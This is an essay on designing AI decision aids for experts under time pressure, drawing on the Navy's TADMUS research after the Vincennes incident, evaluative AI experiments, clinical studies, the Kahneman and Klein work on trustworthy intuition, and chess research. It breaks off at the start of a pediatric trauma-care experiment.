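According to Hutchins and colleagues, the crew had three minutes and 40 seconds to decide. Five people at separate displays reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, but the ship's recordings later showed that it had been climbing. The displays showed only the current altitude, as a number, so anyone who wanted the trend had to remember the last number and subtract. One official investigation suggested that the crew, under stress and fixed on their task, may have distorted the data without realising it. In the terms of data/frame theory, the crew had adopted the frame of an attack and misread the data that should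 have made them question it.

A year earlier, the captain of the USS Stark had made the opposite mistake. He judged an approaching Iraqi jet harmless, and its missiles killed members of his crew. An aid that only made captains slower to fire might have saved the airliner, but it would have made another attack like the one on the Stark more likely. To prevent both disasters, crews needed to be better at telling hostile aircraft from harmless ones. In response, the US Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS.

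The researchers first tested officers on simulated versions of the existing displays. Six pairs, each a commanding officer and the tactical action officer who helps direct the ship's fighting, worked through four scenarios of about 25 minutes. Each scenario had 11 to 14 contacts of interest, meaning aircraft or ships the pair had to identify and deal with. The pairs made an average of 14 serious errors (range 9 to 22) and took only about half the actions their rules of engagement required.

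Many of the errors were lapses of memory. In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report that officers confused contact 7003 with contact 7033, remembered a descending aircraft as climbing, and attributed one aircraft's past behaviour to another. Some kept their first judgment of a contact whatever they learned later. An officer needs about a dozen pieces of information to judge one contact, and several contacts may be changing at once.

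The counts of decisions did not provide this evidence. Although these officers knew their tactics, they often failed because they had lost track of what was happening. But they also forgot actions the rules required, and a reminder could prevent some of those errors without improving anyone's understanding.

### What the Navy's display showed

Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe the prototype that the researchers built. It had six modules:

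- **Track summary** lists the selected contact's course, speed, altitude and range in a readable layout, with the program's own judgment of whether it is a threat.
- **Track history** draws the contact's altitude and range over time, along with the reach of its weapons and the ship's. A descent appears as a falling line.
- **Response manager** shows each planned action, such as a warning, as a bar running from the earliest to the latest point at which it would work. A pointer marks where the contact is now, and colours separate finished actions from those still to do.
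- **Basis for assessment** sets out the evidence for a judgment, the evidence against it, and the assumptions an officer has to accept in order to believe it.
- **Comparison to normal values** uses coloured squares to show which of eight measurements fit a typical threat.
- **Track priority listing and alerts** ranks the contacts by urgency and gives the latest alert and the next action for each.

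Hutchins and colleagues distinguish status displays, which show what is known, from command displays, which give instructions. They describe all six modules as status displays but concede that several have elements of both. The response manager prompts an officer to act, and a ranked list of contacts is a recommendation about where to look.

Morrison and colleagues tested the prototype with eight expert teams. Each team worked through two scenarios with the existing displays alone and two with the prototype added. At set moments the researchers asked the officers which contacts mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. With the prototype, the teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, but not late in it, perhaps because the threats had become obvious.

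Teams with the prototype were also significantly more likely to defend the ship in time against imminent threats. They did not warn more aircraft or direct more fire-control radar at them, which would have been provocative in a peacekeeping mission. They spent less time reading sensor data to each other and asked fewer questions about speed, altitude and identity. When observers checked each minute, the officers were looking at the prototype 66% of the time. The officers rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7.

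This is a good result from real experts working under time pressure. But there were only eight teams, and the researchers could not measure what each module contributed. The priority list nearly answered the question about critical contacts, and the response manager prompted the defensive actions, so the modules that gave directions may have produced much of the improvement.

The officers disliked the module that compared a contact's measurements to normal values, and the researchers dropped it from the next version. The researchers had designed it to support feature matching, the way officers most often judge a contact. The track history also supports feature matching, and officers used it heavily. This may be because its falling line let officers see the pattern for themselves, while the coloured squares in the comparison module showed a ready-made judgement of each measurement.

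### One aircraft, two displays

Suppose an unidentified aircraft takes off from an airport shared by airliners and fighters and flies towards a cruiser. It does not answer radio warnings, but it is climbing inside a civil air corridor.

An aid can combine these facts with the weight of evidence, a measure that Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use for decision aids. The weight of an observation x is

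w = log₂ [ P(x | hostile) / P(x | harmless) ]

The top of the fraction is the probability of seeing x if the aircraft is hostile, and the bottom is the probability of seeing x if it is harmless. With base-2 logarithms, a weight of +1 doubles the odds that the aircraft is hostile, and a weight of −1 halves them. The probabilities below are invented.

| Observation | Probability if hostile | Probability if harmless | Weight |
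|---|---|---|---|
| Does not answer warnings | 80% | 20% | +2 |
| Flies towards the ship | 80% | 40% | +1 |
| Is inside a civil air corridor | 20% | 80% | −2 |
| Is climbing | 10% | 80% | −3 |

If there is one hostile aircraft in this area for every 16 harmless ones, the starting point is −4. Adding the four weights brings it to −6, so the odds are 1 to 64 and the chance that the aircraft is hostile is about 1.5%.

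A recommendation would give only the conclusion, such as "Probably civilian. Do not engage." A display of evidence, in the style of the Navy's basis for assessment, would list the two observations that suggest an attack and the two that count against one. It would also show that judging the aircraft hostile assumes that it carries a weapon and that its pilot can hear the warnings. The commander could then try another radio frequency or send a friendly aircraft to look.

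Suppose somebody enters "descending" by mistake, and the two probabilities for descending are 80% and 10%. The weight changes from −3 to +3, the total becomes 0, and the chance of a hostile aircraft jumps from 1.5% to 50%. On the Vincennes, people misread the altitude although the ship's computer had the correct figure. A program that took the altitude straight from the computer would have avoided that error, even if it displayed only a recommendation. Supporters of the results standard can fairly cite this case, although a line showing the climb might have prevented the error too.

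Showing the evidence is more useful when the data are wrong. Suppose the aircraft is climbing, but an operator has linked it to a military identification signal from another plane. If 64% of hostile aircraft and 1% of harmless ones show such a signal, its weight is +6, and the total is again 0. A screen that shows only "threat: 50%" doesn't reveal that the figure depends on one signal. If the screen shows the evidence, an officer can see that the signal conflicts with the corridor and the climb, and can order a second check. Investigators concluded that someone on the Vincennes had made this kind of mistake.

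Adding the weights also assumes that the observations are independent, given what the aircraft is. An airliner in a corridor near an airport is normally climbing, so counting both its position and its climb in full overstates the case that it is harmless. An officer can allow for this only if the screen shows both observations rather than just a percentage.

### Evidence without a recommendation

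Miller would go further than the Navy did by usually leaving out the recommendation. He describes two friends who both have good judgment. Bluster tells you what to do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller described the two in a talk, only three of more than a hundred people preferred Bluster. This suggests people would like an aid that works like Prudence, but it doesn't show that they would decide better with it.

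He calls an aid like Prudence evaluative AI. In his example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The program highlights the three most likely without ranking them. When the doctor selects one, a type of skin cancer, the program lists the lesion's place on the back, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it. It lists the asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour as evidence against it. The doctor can then look at the other conditions in the same way. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool that does this for images of skin lesions.

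Miller's argument rests on data/frame theory. A recommendation encourages people to fix on one hypothesis, and the usual explanation only supports that hypothesis. Someone who disagrees learns why the program gave its answer but gets no help in testing their own. Miller intends evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions in which people have time to explore the options, and he doubts that it would reduce mental effort. A fire captain with one minute to decide is outside this intended use, although Miller thinks that filtering out unlikely options could also save time in an emergency.

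Le and colleagues tested the idea with 302 members of the public, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the program's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for all three prices but no prediction. The researchers chose the 12 houses so that the program was wrong on half of them. When the program was wrong, people who saw only evidence gave the same answer as it did 53% of the time, compared with 74% for those who saw its prediction. When it was right, the evidence-only group gave a different answer 24% of the time, compared with 18% for the other group. The evidence-only group took no longer overall.

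The balance between these two kinds of mistake depends on how often the program is right. If the percentages stayed the same and both kinds did equal harm, showing a prediction would lead to fewer mistakes than showing the evidence once the program was right in more than about three-quarters of cases. The choice of houses therefore favoured showing the evidence.

In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), 375 participants estimated the chance that each of four people earned more than the median income. The program used in the experiment was correct for 15 of 20 people. Participants who could open evidence for and against did no better than those with no aid or only a recommendation. Their average score was the worst of the five groups, though the differences could be due to chance. They took about 52 seconds per person judged, compared with 41 for participants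 with no aid or only a recommendation.

The participants in both experiments were lay people with no expert intuition to test and no deadline. The results show that withholding a recommendation does not reliably improve decisions, but they provide little evidence about a captain who already has a frame in mind and needs to know what contradicts it.

### Eight kinds of information in intensive care

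*Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, the study of AI for clinicians, comes closer to expert practice. Venkatesh Sivaraman and colleagues studied the treatment of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors must decide quickly how much fluid to give, whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure, and when to remove excess fluid with diuretics.

The researchers joined six care teams on their morning rounds in four hospitals. Clinicians saw little use for AI where guidelines already settle the treatment, except to confirm that they were following the guidelines. They were more interested in help with questions on which experts differ, such as how much fluid to give. One doctor called a specialised unit an "evidence-free zone".

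In the second part, 25 physicians thought aloud while they planned treatment for four patients from real hospital records. They had AI information for three of the patients and none for the fourth. The program found the 100 most similar past patients and used them to produce eight kinds of information, in various combinations. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* traces how each kind affected the physicians' reasoning:

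| Information shown | Main effects on reasoning |
|---|---|
| Typical features of the case | None observed |
| Unusual features of the case | Physicians looked again at signs that conflicted |
| Risk of a bad outcome | A moderate risk led them to gather more information; a high or low one could confirm their view |
| Difference in risk between plans | They chose between plans, doubted their own, or found a new explanation; no difference reassured them that either plan was reasonable |
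| How often other clinicians used a plan | A rare plan made them think again; a common one reassured them |
| Whether other clinicians agreed on one plan | Agreement helped them choose; disagreement suggested there was no single right answer |
| Mention of a plan | They considered an option they might have missed |
| Recommended plan | They accepted it, adapted it, or rejected it and gave reasons |

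Physicians responded to the unusual features much as data/frame theory would predict. For one patient, the program pointed out a history of heart valve disease, a reason to be careful with fluid, but a recent scan showed no current disease. This prompted four of the five physicians who saw it to look for more signs. They decided that the problem had resolved and concluded that the patient could tolerate more fluid. None of the six physicians who had no AI for this patient gave more than a litre.

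Some clinicians wanted this kind of prompt only after they had formed their own impression, which fits Rudolph's finding about jumping to a conclusion and then testing it. But the study did not measure whether the decisions were better, and giving more fluid with confidence helps only if the patient needs it. The 25 physicians were also still in specialist training, so more experienced doctors might use the information differently.

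### Attention and influence

One objection is that evidence takes attention, which is scarce in an emergency. In Kornowicz's experiment, the evidence added about ten seconds to a decision that otherwise took 41 seconds. A captain may not have ten seconds, and is not watching the building while reading a screen.

Defenders reply that a good display replaces work instead of adding to it. When a line on the screen shows altitude falling, an officer doesn't have to remember one altitude and subtract another, and the Navy teams needed to talk less when they had the prototype. This reply is convincing for information that people already need and now have to piece together, but less convincing for a list of arguments about three hypotheses.

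Another reply is to provide the help earlier. Zelun Tony Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 32 professional pilots who had to divert to another airport. Their "continuous support" pointed out the limitations of nearby airports while the flight was still normal, so that pilots would already understand their options when something went wrong. Pilots decided faster when they had both this support and recommendations. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* also cites work by Zhang and colleagues on how pilots can benefit from a system even when they know it misses some nuances of their decisions, but notes that these findings rest on pilots' perceptions, not observed behaviour. Early support suits a flight better than a house fire, because a flight has hours of calm before most emergencies. Whether to give information or recommendations once an emergency has begun is a separate question, which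 researchers have tested directly in trauma care.

Critics also point out that whoever selects the information influences the decision. For one patient in the intensive care study, of the 19 physicians who saw diuretics mentioned, 12 considered using them, compared with one of the six who had no AI. Nine of the 12 prescribed them. With groups this small, a difference that large in how many physicians considered diuretics would arise by chance about 7% of the time, but it suggests that naming an option can influence people without recommending it.

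Misleading evidence can influence people even more. For one house in a follow-up study by Le and colleagues, the evidence strongly favoured a medium price, and every participant who saw the evidence for all three prices chose medium, although the true price was high. Leaving out the recommendation did not protect them, because the evidence came from the same faulty model. It may even have made the error harder to resist, because participants reached the conclusion themselves and had no recommendation to question.

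Every designer has to select what to show, and a recommendation is a much narrower selection than a page of evidence. The Navy's researchers let officers call up the raw data on any contact, which officers had said they wanted to see before deciding to fire. This access is a safeguard when people have time to use it. Designers can also measure how their selection affects decisions by showing the same case with different information and comparing the results, as the intensive care study did on a small scale. If one extra line on the screen changes what most experts do, the designers should have to justify that line as carefully as they would a recommendation.

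### Measuring understanding

An aid that supports sensemaking is hard to judge because nobody can see understanding directly. How well a crew does is an imperfect measure of how well it understood the situation, because chance also affects the result.

The most direct method is to ask people, as the Navy's researchers did when they had officers name the most important contacts. In a widely used version by the engineer Mica Endsley, the experimenter freezes a simulation, blanks the screens, and asks people what is around them, what it means and what will happen next. Some questions have factual answers, such as an aircraft's altitude. Others can only be scored against expert opinion, so an officer who understands the situation better than the experts will lose marks. The questions may also draw people's attention to things they would otherwise have missed, and Endsley's version can't be used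 during a real event such as a fire, which can't be frozen.

Researchers therefore also look for indirect signs. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, describes the plan for the programme's final experiment. Eight six-person teams would use a simulator of existing displays, and another eight would also have a newer version of the prototype and special training. Officers would name the most threatening contacts, observers would score each team's actions and teamwork, and team members would rate their own workload. A camera would record one officer's gaze and pupil size 250 times a second to show which parts of the display the officer used and when mental effort rose.

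These measures can show that people are working hard or looking in the right place, but not that they understand the situation. Five people on the Vincennes reported the wrong altitude trend. Scores for a team's actions come closer to measuring results, but Johnston and colleagues say that getting observers to agree on them had been a major challenge.

Experiments on evaluative AI use people's confidence instead. People who understand a situation should be sure when they are right and doubtful when they are wrong. The Brier score measures this by squaring the difference between the probability a person gives an answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the experiment by Le and colleagues, the average score was 0.27 for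 people who saw the evidence for every price and 0.29 for those who saw a prediction. That improvement is modest, and people can also score well by copying a good program's probabilities without understanding anything.

Kornowicz checked for this by asking people how they had decided. Those with no aid mentioned an average of 3.1 facts about the people they were judging, such as age or education, while those who could open the evidence mentioned 1.6. The second group may have found it easier to write that they had used the AI, but they could also have handed over some of the thinking that the evidence was supposed to support.

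Data/frame theory suggests a more demanding test. Researchers could give crews a false first impression in a simulation, introduce facts that contradict it one at a time, and count how many the crew receives before questioning the frame. An aid that supports sensemaking should lower that number. The test would also need scenarios in which the first impression is right and the contradictory reading is faulty, because otherwise a crew that abandoned every frame at the first contradiction would get the best score.

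## When expert intuition deserves trust

Copying an expert, or showing someone the evidence and leaving the decision to them, makes sense only if that person decides well. The fireground study could not show how good its officers were, because they were selected by length of service and nobody scored their decisions.

Kahneman and Klein worked together for several years to determine when people should trust a professional's intuition. Kahneman was known for finding flaws in intuitive judgment and Klein for studying people who were good at it, so they expected to disagree about much. They agreed on most points and subtitled their 2009 paper "A Failure to Disagree".

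### Valid cues and the chance to learn them

The two psychologists adopt Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as simply recognition. A cue in the situation brings up information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. A nurse can sense that an infant is ill without being able to list the cues, just as a small child can recognise a dog without being able to list them. By one estimate, chess masters recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about ten years of serious play to learn.

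If intuition is recognition, it deserves trust only when the situation contains cues that reliably indicate what will happen or which action will work, a property known as environment validity. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein think it very likely that there are early signs that a building is about to collapse or that an infant will soon become obviously sick. They think it unlikely that public information can predict a share price, because the price would already reflect that information.

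A valid environment can still be very uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but the better bet reliably improves the chance of winning, so practice improves skill. The paper also classes warfare as valid but uncertain.

Some environments give quick, clear feedback that is misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called them "wicked", and his best example is a doctor in the early twentieth century who often predicted which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked patients by feeling their tongues, and he infected many of them because he didn't wash his hands in between. Each case he caused made him more confident in his intuition. A program trained on his ward's records would also have learned to treat his predictions as reliable.

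### Skill in some tasks and not others

In 1992 James Shanteau reviewed research on which occupations develop real expertise. Kahneman and Klein reproduce his lists:

| What the research found | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Real expertise | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
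| Poor performance despite experience | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Some of each | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

The people in the last row are good at some of their tasks and poor at others. An auditor may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud badly. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the norm. A designer should therefore ask how good someone is at a particular judgment, since a nurse or captain makes dozens of different kinds.

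Firefighters are on neither list. Shanteau also found that expertise develops more easily when people judge things that don't change as they are being judged, such as soil and grain. This suggests that expertise is harder for fire officers to develop, because fires change by the minute. Kahneman and Klein report the finding but don't make it one of their conditions.

Klein and Kahneman had different failures in mind. Klein was thinking of experts doing their usual job in an unfamiliar situation, such as firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. He believes good experts often notice when something doesn't fit. Kahneman was thinking of people who use their knowledge for a different purpose, such as a financial analyst who can judge whether a company will sell its products and assumes this also shows whether its shares are cheap. Nothing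 looks odd to the analyst, and the feedback arrives years later, if at all.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

People feel confident when their information fits together into a simple story, even if the information is bad. An intuition that comes from skill also feels the same as one that comes from a mental shortcut. For instance, people who hear that Julie, a student about to graduate, could read fluently at age four usually guess that her grades are about as exceptional as her early reading. Statistically, the best guess is

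predicted grade = r × reading

where both are in standard deviations above the average and r is the correlation between them. If Julie was two standard deviations ahead in reading and r is 0.2, the best guess for her grades is only 0.4 standard deviations above average. The higher guess feels right because it matches what people know about her.

Repetition also raises confidence more than it should. In an interview with the consulting firm McKinsey, Kahneman described people guessing the number of coins in a jar. Averaging many independent guesses gives a more accurate answer, but if people hear each other's guesses, the first influences the rest. Suppose n people make estimates whose errors each have variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

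σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If five estimates each have error variance σ² and their errors are independent, the error variance of their average is a fifth of σ². If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, it is 84% of σ², so five estimates are hardly better than one. A commander who hears five matching reports can't easily tell which case applies. An aid could help by showing that four of the five came from the same radar, or from people on the same radio channel.

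Kahneman and Klein observe that weather forecasters and engineers, unlike some other experts, typically refuse to judge matters outside their field. They credit standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. Confidence is probably a better sign of accuracy in those professions, but the designer of an AI decision aid would still need to check it against results.

### When formulas do better

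Formulas clearly outperform people in two situations, according to the 2009 paper. One is very low validity, where the cues are so weak that people miss them or apply them inconsistently. Few borrowers default, for example, and the signs are faint, so lenders have largely replaced loan officers' judgments with formulas. The other is very high validity, where almost anyone would get the answer right but people occasionally lose attention. Automatic trains at airports are an example.

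Klein's side of the field insisted that a good formula is hard to build, and Kahneman accepted their account of what it requires. Designers need the right list of cues, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and conditions that are unlikely to change.

The two situations leave out cases like chess. Chess is among the clearest examples of a valid environment in which people develop real skill, yet programs now play far better than any human. They win partly because people lose concentration, but also because they search through far more moves. Meeting the two conditions therefore shows that an expert is skilled, but the expert could still be worse than a program.

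Kahneman and Klein also argued that people will find simple, valid cues if they get enough experience and rapid feedback. Valid cues may still go unnoticed if nobody has had a reason to learn them. In 2018, researchers at Google showed that a neural network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors had not known was possible. Doctors had never practised this because they can look at the patient. An AI aid may find other overlooked cues that matter more.

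### Where Kahneman and Klein still differed

Kahneman and Klein still disagreed on points that affect the design of aids. Kahneman usually saw resistance to formulas as an obstacle to overcome, while Klein saw it as a reason to doubt the formulas. In the McKinsey interview, Kahneman was more wary of intuition about unusual problems and wanted people to postpone it until they had gathered the facts. Klein thought that stifling intuition could make people miss insights, and that people need an early impression to know which facts to look for.

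They also disagreed about checklists. Klein likes them for repetitive tasks such as preparing an aircraft for take-off. In a confusing situation, he argued, people need expertise to see whether the conditions on a checklist hold before they can follow its instructions. Kahneman replied that people need checklists most when validity is low, because that is when they are overconfident. The two have different kinds of checklist in mind. With Kahneman's, people would have to say where every number came from, which a commander could do without recognising anything about the fire.

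Klein and Kahneman reversed their usual roles when they discussed time pressure. Klein said that people should never simply trust their gut and should always evaluate what it tells them. Kahneman said that people with no time have to follow their intuition. Klein also suggested showing people a list of what they have explained away, because those who form an early impression lose track of how much there is. This task would suit a decision aid, which could keep the list during an emergency when nobody else is free to do it.

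### Problems with the two conditions

Kahneman and Klein describe firefighting and medicine as environments of "fairly high validity", but they didn't measure the validity of either. In politics, Philip Tetlock had found that highly educated experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term forecasts. Kahneman and Klein concluded that nobody could do the task, and asked readers to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. They may well be right, but if we judge an environment's validity by whether experts succeed in it, we can't use validity to predict where experts will succeed.

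A better test is whether anyone or anything can predict the outcome from the available cues. Tetlock later ran such a test in a forecasting tournament that began in 2011. Many questions were about events less than a year away, and he scored every forecast. Some volunteers did very well, and the best in one year mostly stayed near the top the next, which luck would not explain. Short-term political forecasting therefore has some validity, even if forecasts for decades ahead have none.

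The conditions also don't guarantee skill. Baseball scouts watch thousands of players and can look up how each one turned out, but Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that many gave too much weight to appearance and too little to more useful information. A fire service therefore has to check whether its captains have learned what their experience could have taught them, for instance by pausing films of real fires and asking what will happen next.

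### The first option that comes to mind

If experts recognise situations, the first option they think of should usually be a good one. Chess is convenient for testing this because strong players and computers can grade every move. Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995), in *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, had players think aloud as they chose their moves, and found that the first moves they considered were much better than randomly chosen legal moves. This standard is easy to meet, since most legal moves in a typical position are poor.

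Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab tested handball players' intuition in an experiment reported in *Take The First* (2003). Bennis and Pachur describe the method in *Simple Heuristics that Help Us Win* (2011). Teenage club players watched ten seconds of a match before the picture froze, then named the first option that came to mind for the player with the ball. They then had 45 seconds to think of more options and pick the best. Four coaches from professional-level teams rated all the options.

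The coaches judged first options appropriate more often than later ones. The players stuck with their first option about 60% of the time and would have done better overall if they had always done so. But the experimenters had told them to keep producing options, and the players got no new information from the frozen picture as they did. At a fire, new information, such as a report from the second floor, might arrive within 45 seconds.

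In chess, whether quick choices are as good as slower ones depends on the player's strength. Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, tested 34 players in three groups, with average Elo ratings of 1,659, 2,227 and 2,506. A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to win about 76% of the available game points. Each player had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to add others, and four minutes to settle on the best. The first moves players named were better than the second, and the second were better than the third. Time pressure didn't harm the strongest group's choices, but the other players chose better moves when they had more time.

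Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the test with 92 mostly weaker players from the German chess association, using the same four positions. The players' first moves were not reliably better than their later ones, and they kept the first in only 37% of cases. Better players also listed more moves, although the researchers had expected fewer.

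In the study by Raab and colleagues, experts gave the players' quick choices a mean rating of 2.32 and the choices made with more time a mean of 2.93, on a scale where the best moves got 5. The gain was 0.89 in positions that called for a concrete tactic and 0.34 in those that called for long-term planning. These averages suggest that the extra time helped, although Raab and colleagues conclude that the quick choices were no worse. The players were capable amateurs. Many junior officers may have reached a similar stage in their own field, so their first ideas deserve less protection from an aid's influence than a veteran's do.

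### Whether experts gain from more time

In 1988 Calderwood, Klein and Crandall compared moves from ordinary tournament games with moves from blitz games, in which players have only a few seconds per move. Playing faster hurt the quality of masters' moves little and that of weaker players' moves much more. This fits the view that masters rely mostly on recognition, but only if a few seconds are too short for anything else. *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) disputes that assumption and reports that stronger players also calculate more accurately.

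In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making* (2012), Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues gave chess experts and weaker players tactical problems that each had a clear best move. A chess program scored the move each player preferred at the start and at the end. Both groups improved significantly with extra thought, on both easy and hard problems. Moxley later found that the experts' lead over weaker players was about the same whatever the time limit, even at five seconds. Recognition can explain why experts are ahead after five seconds, but they evidently still benefit from thinking longer.

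In *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007), Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas found that differences in skill predicted the winner less well as games got faster, both online and in world championship matches. They inferred that slow thinking matters at least as much to strong players as to weak ones. But time pressure could also have made both players blunder at random, which would help the weaker player, so the result may not show how the stronger one thinks.

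Chess players think for longer when no good move comes to mind, so their slower moves tend to be worse. Neuroscience News' *Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions* describes a recent study of professional tournaments by Uwe Sunde and colleagues, in which faster moves were better on average, even after the researchers allowed for the difficulty of the position and the time pressure. The headline gets the cause wrong, because players with more total time made better moves, as Silicon Canals points out. A captain's hesitation may likewise be a useful sign that recognition has failed and that this is a moment to offer help.

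A strong chess player's first idea is usually good, and checking usually improves it. A computer can do some of that checking in the second or two a commander has. This is a reason to let an experienced person act on a first impression while the aid checks it for flaws. Chess players see the whole board, though, and a program that checks a fire captain's plan may have less information about the building than the captain does.

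### A floor about to collapse

There is good reason to trust a fire captain's judgment that a floor will fail. A failing floor gives physical signs, and the captain soon sees clearly whether it holds. Withdrawing the crew doesn't affect whether the floor falls, so the captain can still learn whether the judgment was right. But even a long career may include only a few collapses to learn from, which weakens the case for trust.

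An aid should use the same cues as experienced officers, including combinations such as a room that is hot but quiet. It should also make up for what an officer can't learn in one career, by pooling records of collapses from many fire services and warning the captain when a building has an unfamiliar type of floor. Experience with older floors is misleading in such a building, and the room may look normal.

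It should leave alone an order to withdraw. Let L be the harm if the floor falls with the crew on it, and c the harm of pulling them off a floor that would have held. If p is the probability of collapse, withdrawing is better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × c, which means when

p > c / (c + L)

If staying when the danger is real is 50 times as bad as leaving when it isn't, the crew should leave whenever the probability of danger is above about 2%. A captain whose sense of dread is right only one time in ten should still act on it. If someone is trapped inside and staying wrongly is only four times as bad as leaving wrongly, the threshold rises to 20%, and the same feeling is not enough. How far to trust an intuition therefore depends on the stakes as well as on how often it is right.

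### Infection in a newborn

Neonatal nurses see many infants, and a blood test soon shows whether they were right to suspect an infection. Kahneman and Klein add that follow-up research at a different hospital confirmed the nurses' cues, and that a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Klein's colleagues turned the cues into a training programme. A formula is also feasible here, because hospitals have a measurable outcome and many similar cases.

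An aid should use the same cues as the nurses but correct how people weigh them. Meehl had complained that clinicians neglect how common a condition is. If 20 of 1,000 infants have an infection, and a nurse becomes worried about 80% of the infected infants and 5% of the others, she worries about 16 infants who are infected and 49 who are not. Only about a quarter of her alarms are correct, even though she is very good at recognizing infection.

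A second sign helps a great deal. If a monitor detects a change in heartbeat in 60% of infected infants and 6% of the others, independently of the nurse's judgment, then about 77% of the infants flagged by both are infected. The figure is lower if the nurse and the monitor are both responding to the same pauses in breathing.

In a trial published in 2011, Moorman and colleagues tested a monitor that calculates a risk score from heartbeat patterns. They randomly assigned about 3,000 very small premature infants to two groups and showed staff the scores for only one. In that group 8.1% died, compared with 10.2% in the other. Deaths were not the trial's main measure, so the result is less certain than it looks, but it suggests that an aid can detect something good nurses can't see. Nurses should still be free to ask for a test when the score is low, since they may have noticed the infant's colour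 or an unusual stillness.

### The order of treatment after an attack

After a bombing with forty casualties, a medic's skill covers only part of the decision about whom to treat first. Medics judge bleeding and breathing in their daily work and soon learn whether they were right. Few have ever ranked forty people at once, and those who did never saw what a different order would have achieved.

Judging a casualty to be beyond help can bring about the outcome it predicts, as in the typhoid ward. Suppose a medic passes over ten casualties as beyond help, and three of them would have survived with treatment. Without treatment all ten die, so the medic appears to have been right about all of them. An aid trained on the records would learn that such patients always die. Its designers could avoid this by using cases from quieter days, when hospitals treated people with similar injuries.

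The aid should copy how medics read a patient's condition. It should correct lapses of memory, for example by tracking who has waited longest since anyone last checked on them, and it should flag patients labelled "beyond help" for reassessment whenever more staff arrive. Medics have no expert skill for it to copy in deciding whether one person's slim chance outweighs three people's good ones, because practice doesn't reveal the right weights. The aid should leave those weights to the service's rules and, within them, to the medic.

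### A novel air battle

Warfare may be a valid environment overall, but that doesn't make a battle manager skilled at a kind of battle nobody has fought. The manager's expertise is in the individual parts of a battle. Experienced staff know from exercises and real flights how long refuelling takes and which sensors fail in cloud, and an aid should check every plan it proposes against the same knowledge. It should also make up for the weaknesses that hampered the staff in the Air Force's experiment, where they had too few ideas and forgot details.

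Nobody has good feedback on how a real enemy will respond to a new plan. Staff and software can both practise in simulations, but a simulated enemy does what its designers expected, so practice against it may teach the wrong lesson. If an aid gives a plan an 83% chance of success, that figure mostly describes how the plan performs in the simulation. The aid should leave the figure out and list the assumptions behind the plan instead.

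Klein's "premortem", which Kahneman also admired, suits this situation. The team imagines that the plan has already failed, and everyone takes two minutes to write down why. Kahneman and Klein explain that people think of more criticisms when they treat failure as certain. An aid could add its own reasons, preferably after the staff have written theirs, so that its list doesn't influence theirs.

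## Whether recommendations or information help more under time pressure

An aid can wait to give its advice until people have thought for themselves, but only if there is time for both. When a badly injured child reaches a trauma centre, the doctors in charge may have minutes to decide whether the child needs a blood transfusion or brain surgery. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested what an aid should show doctors in that time.

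### Twelve injured children

The researchers first asked 19 physicians at a children's hospital in Washington what they would want from an aid. Seventeen wanted it to recommend treatments, and 15 wanted to see the patient information behind its output. In later interviews, some doctors worried about having to overrule a recommendation. Others disliked vagueness, and one said a "medium risk" label would make them ask, "is it recommended, or is it not?"

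Thirty-five clinicians from six health systems then took part in an online experiment. Twenty-two were in training as residents or fellows. One of the 35 had technical trouble, so the analysis covers 34. Each worked through 12 cases based on real patients, chosen because the right treatment was hard to judge. A recorded voice gave the ambulance crew's report, the vital signs and then the examination findings. The recording lasted 91 seconds on average, and the clinicians had another 30 seconds to finish. They decided on both treatments in every case, for a total of 816 decisions.

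In three of the cases, the clinicians had no aid. In another three, a display collected the facts as the voice reported them and marked abnormal or changing vital signs. In the remaining six, the same display added a risk estimate and a recommendation for each treatment when the recording ended. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its mistakes. Three of the 12 recommendations each clinician received were wrong.

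| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information and recommendation, against no aid | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information alone, against no aid | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
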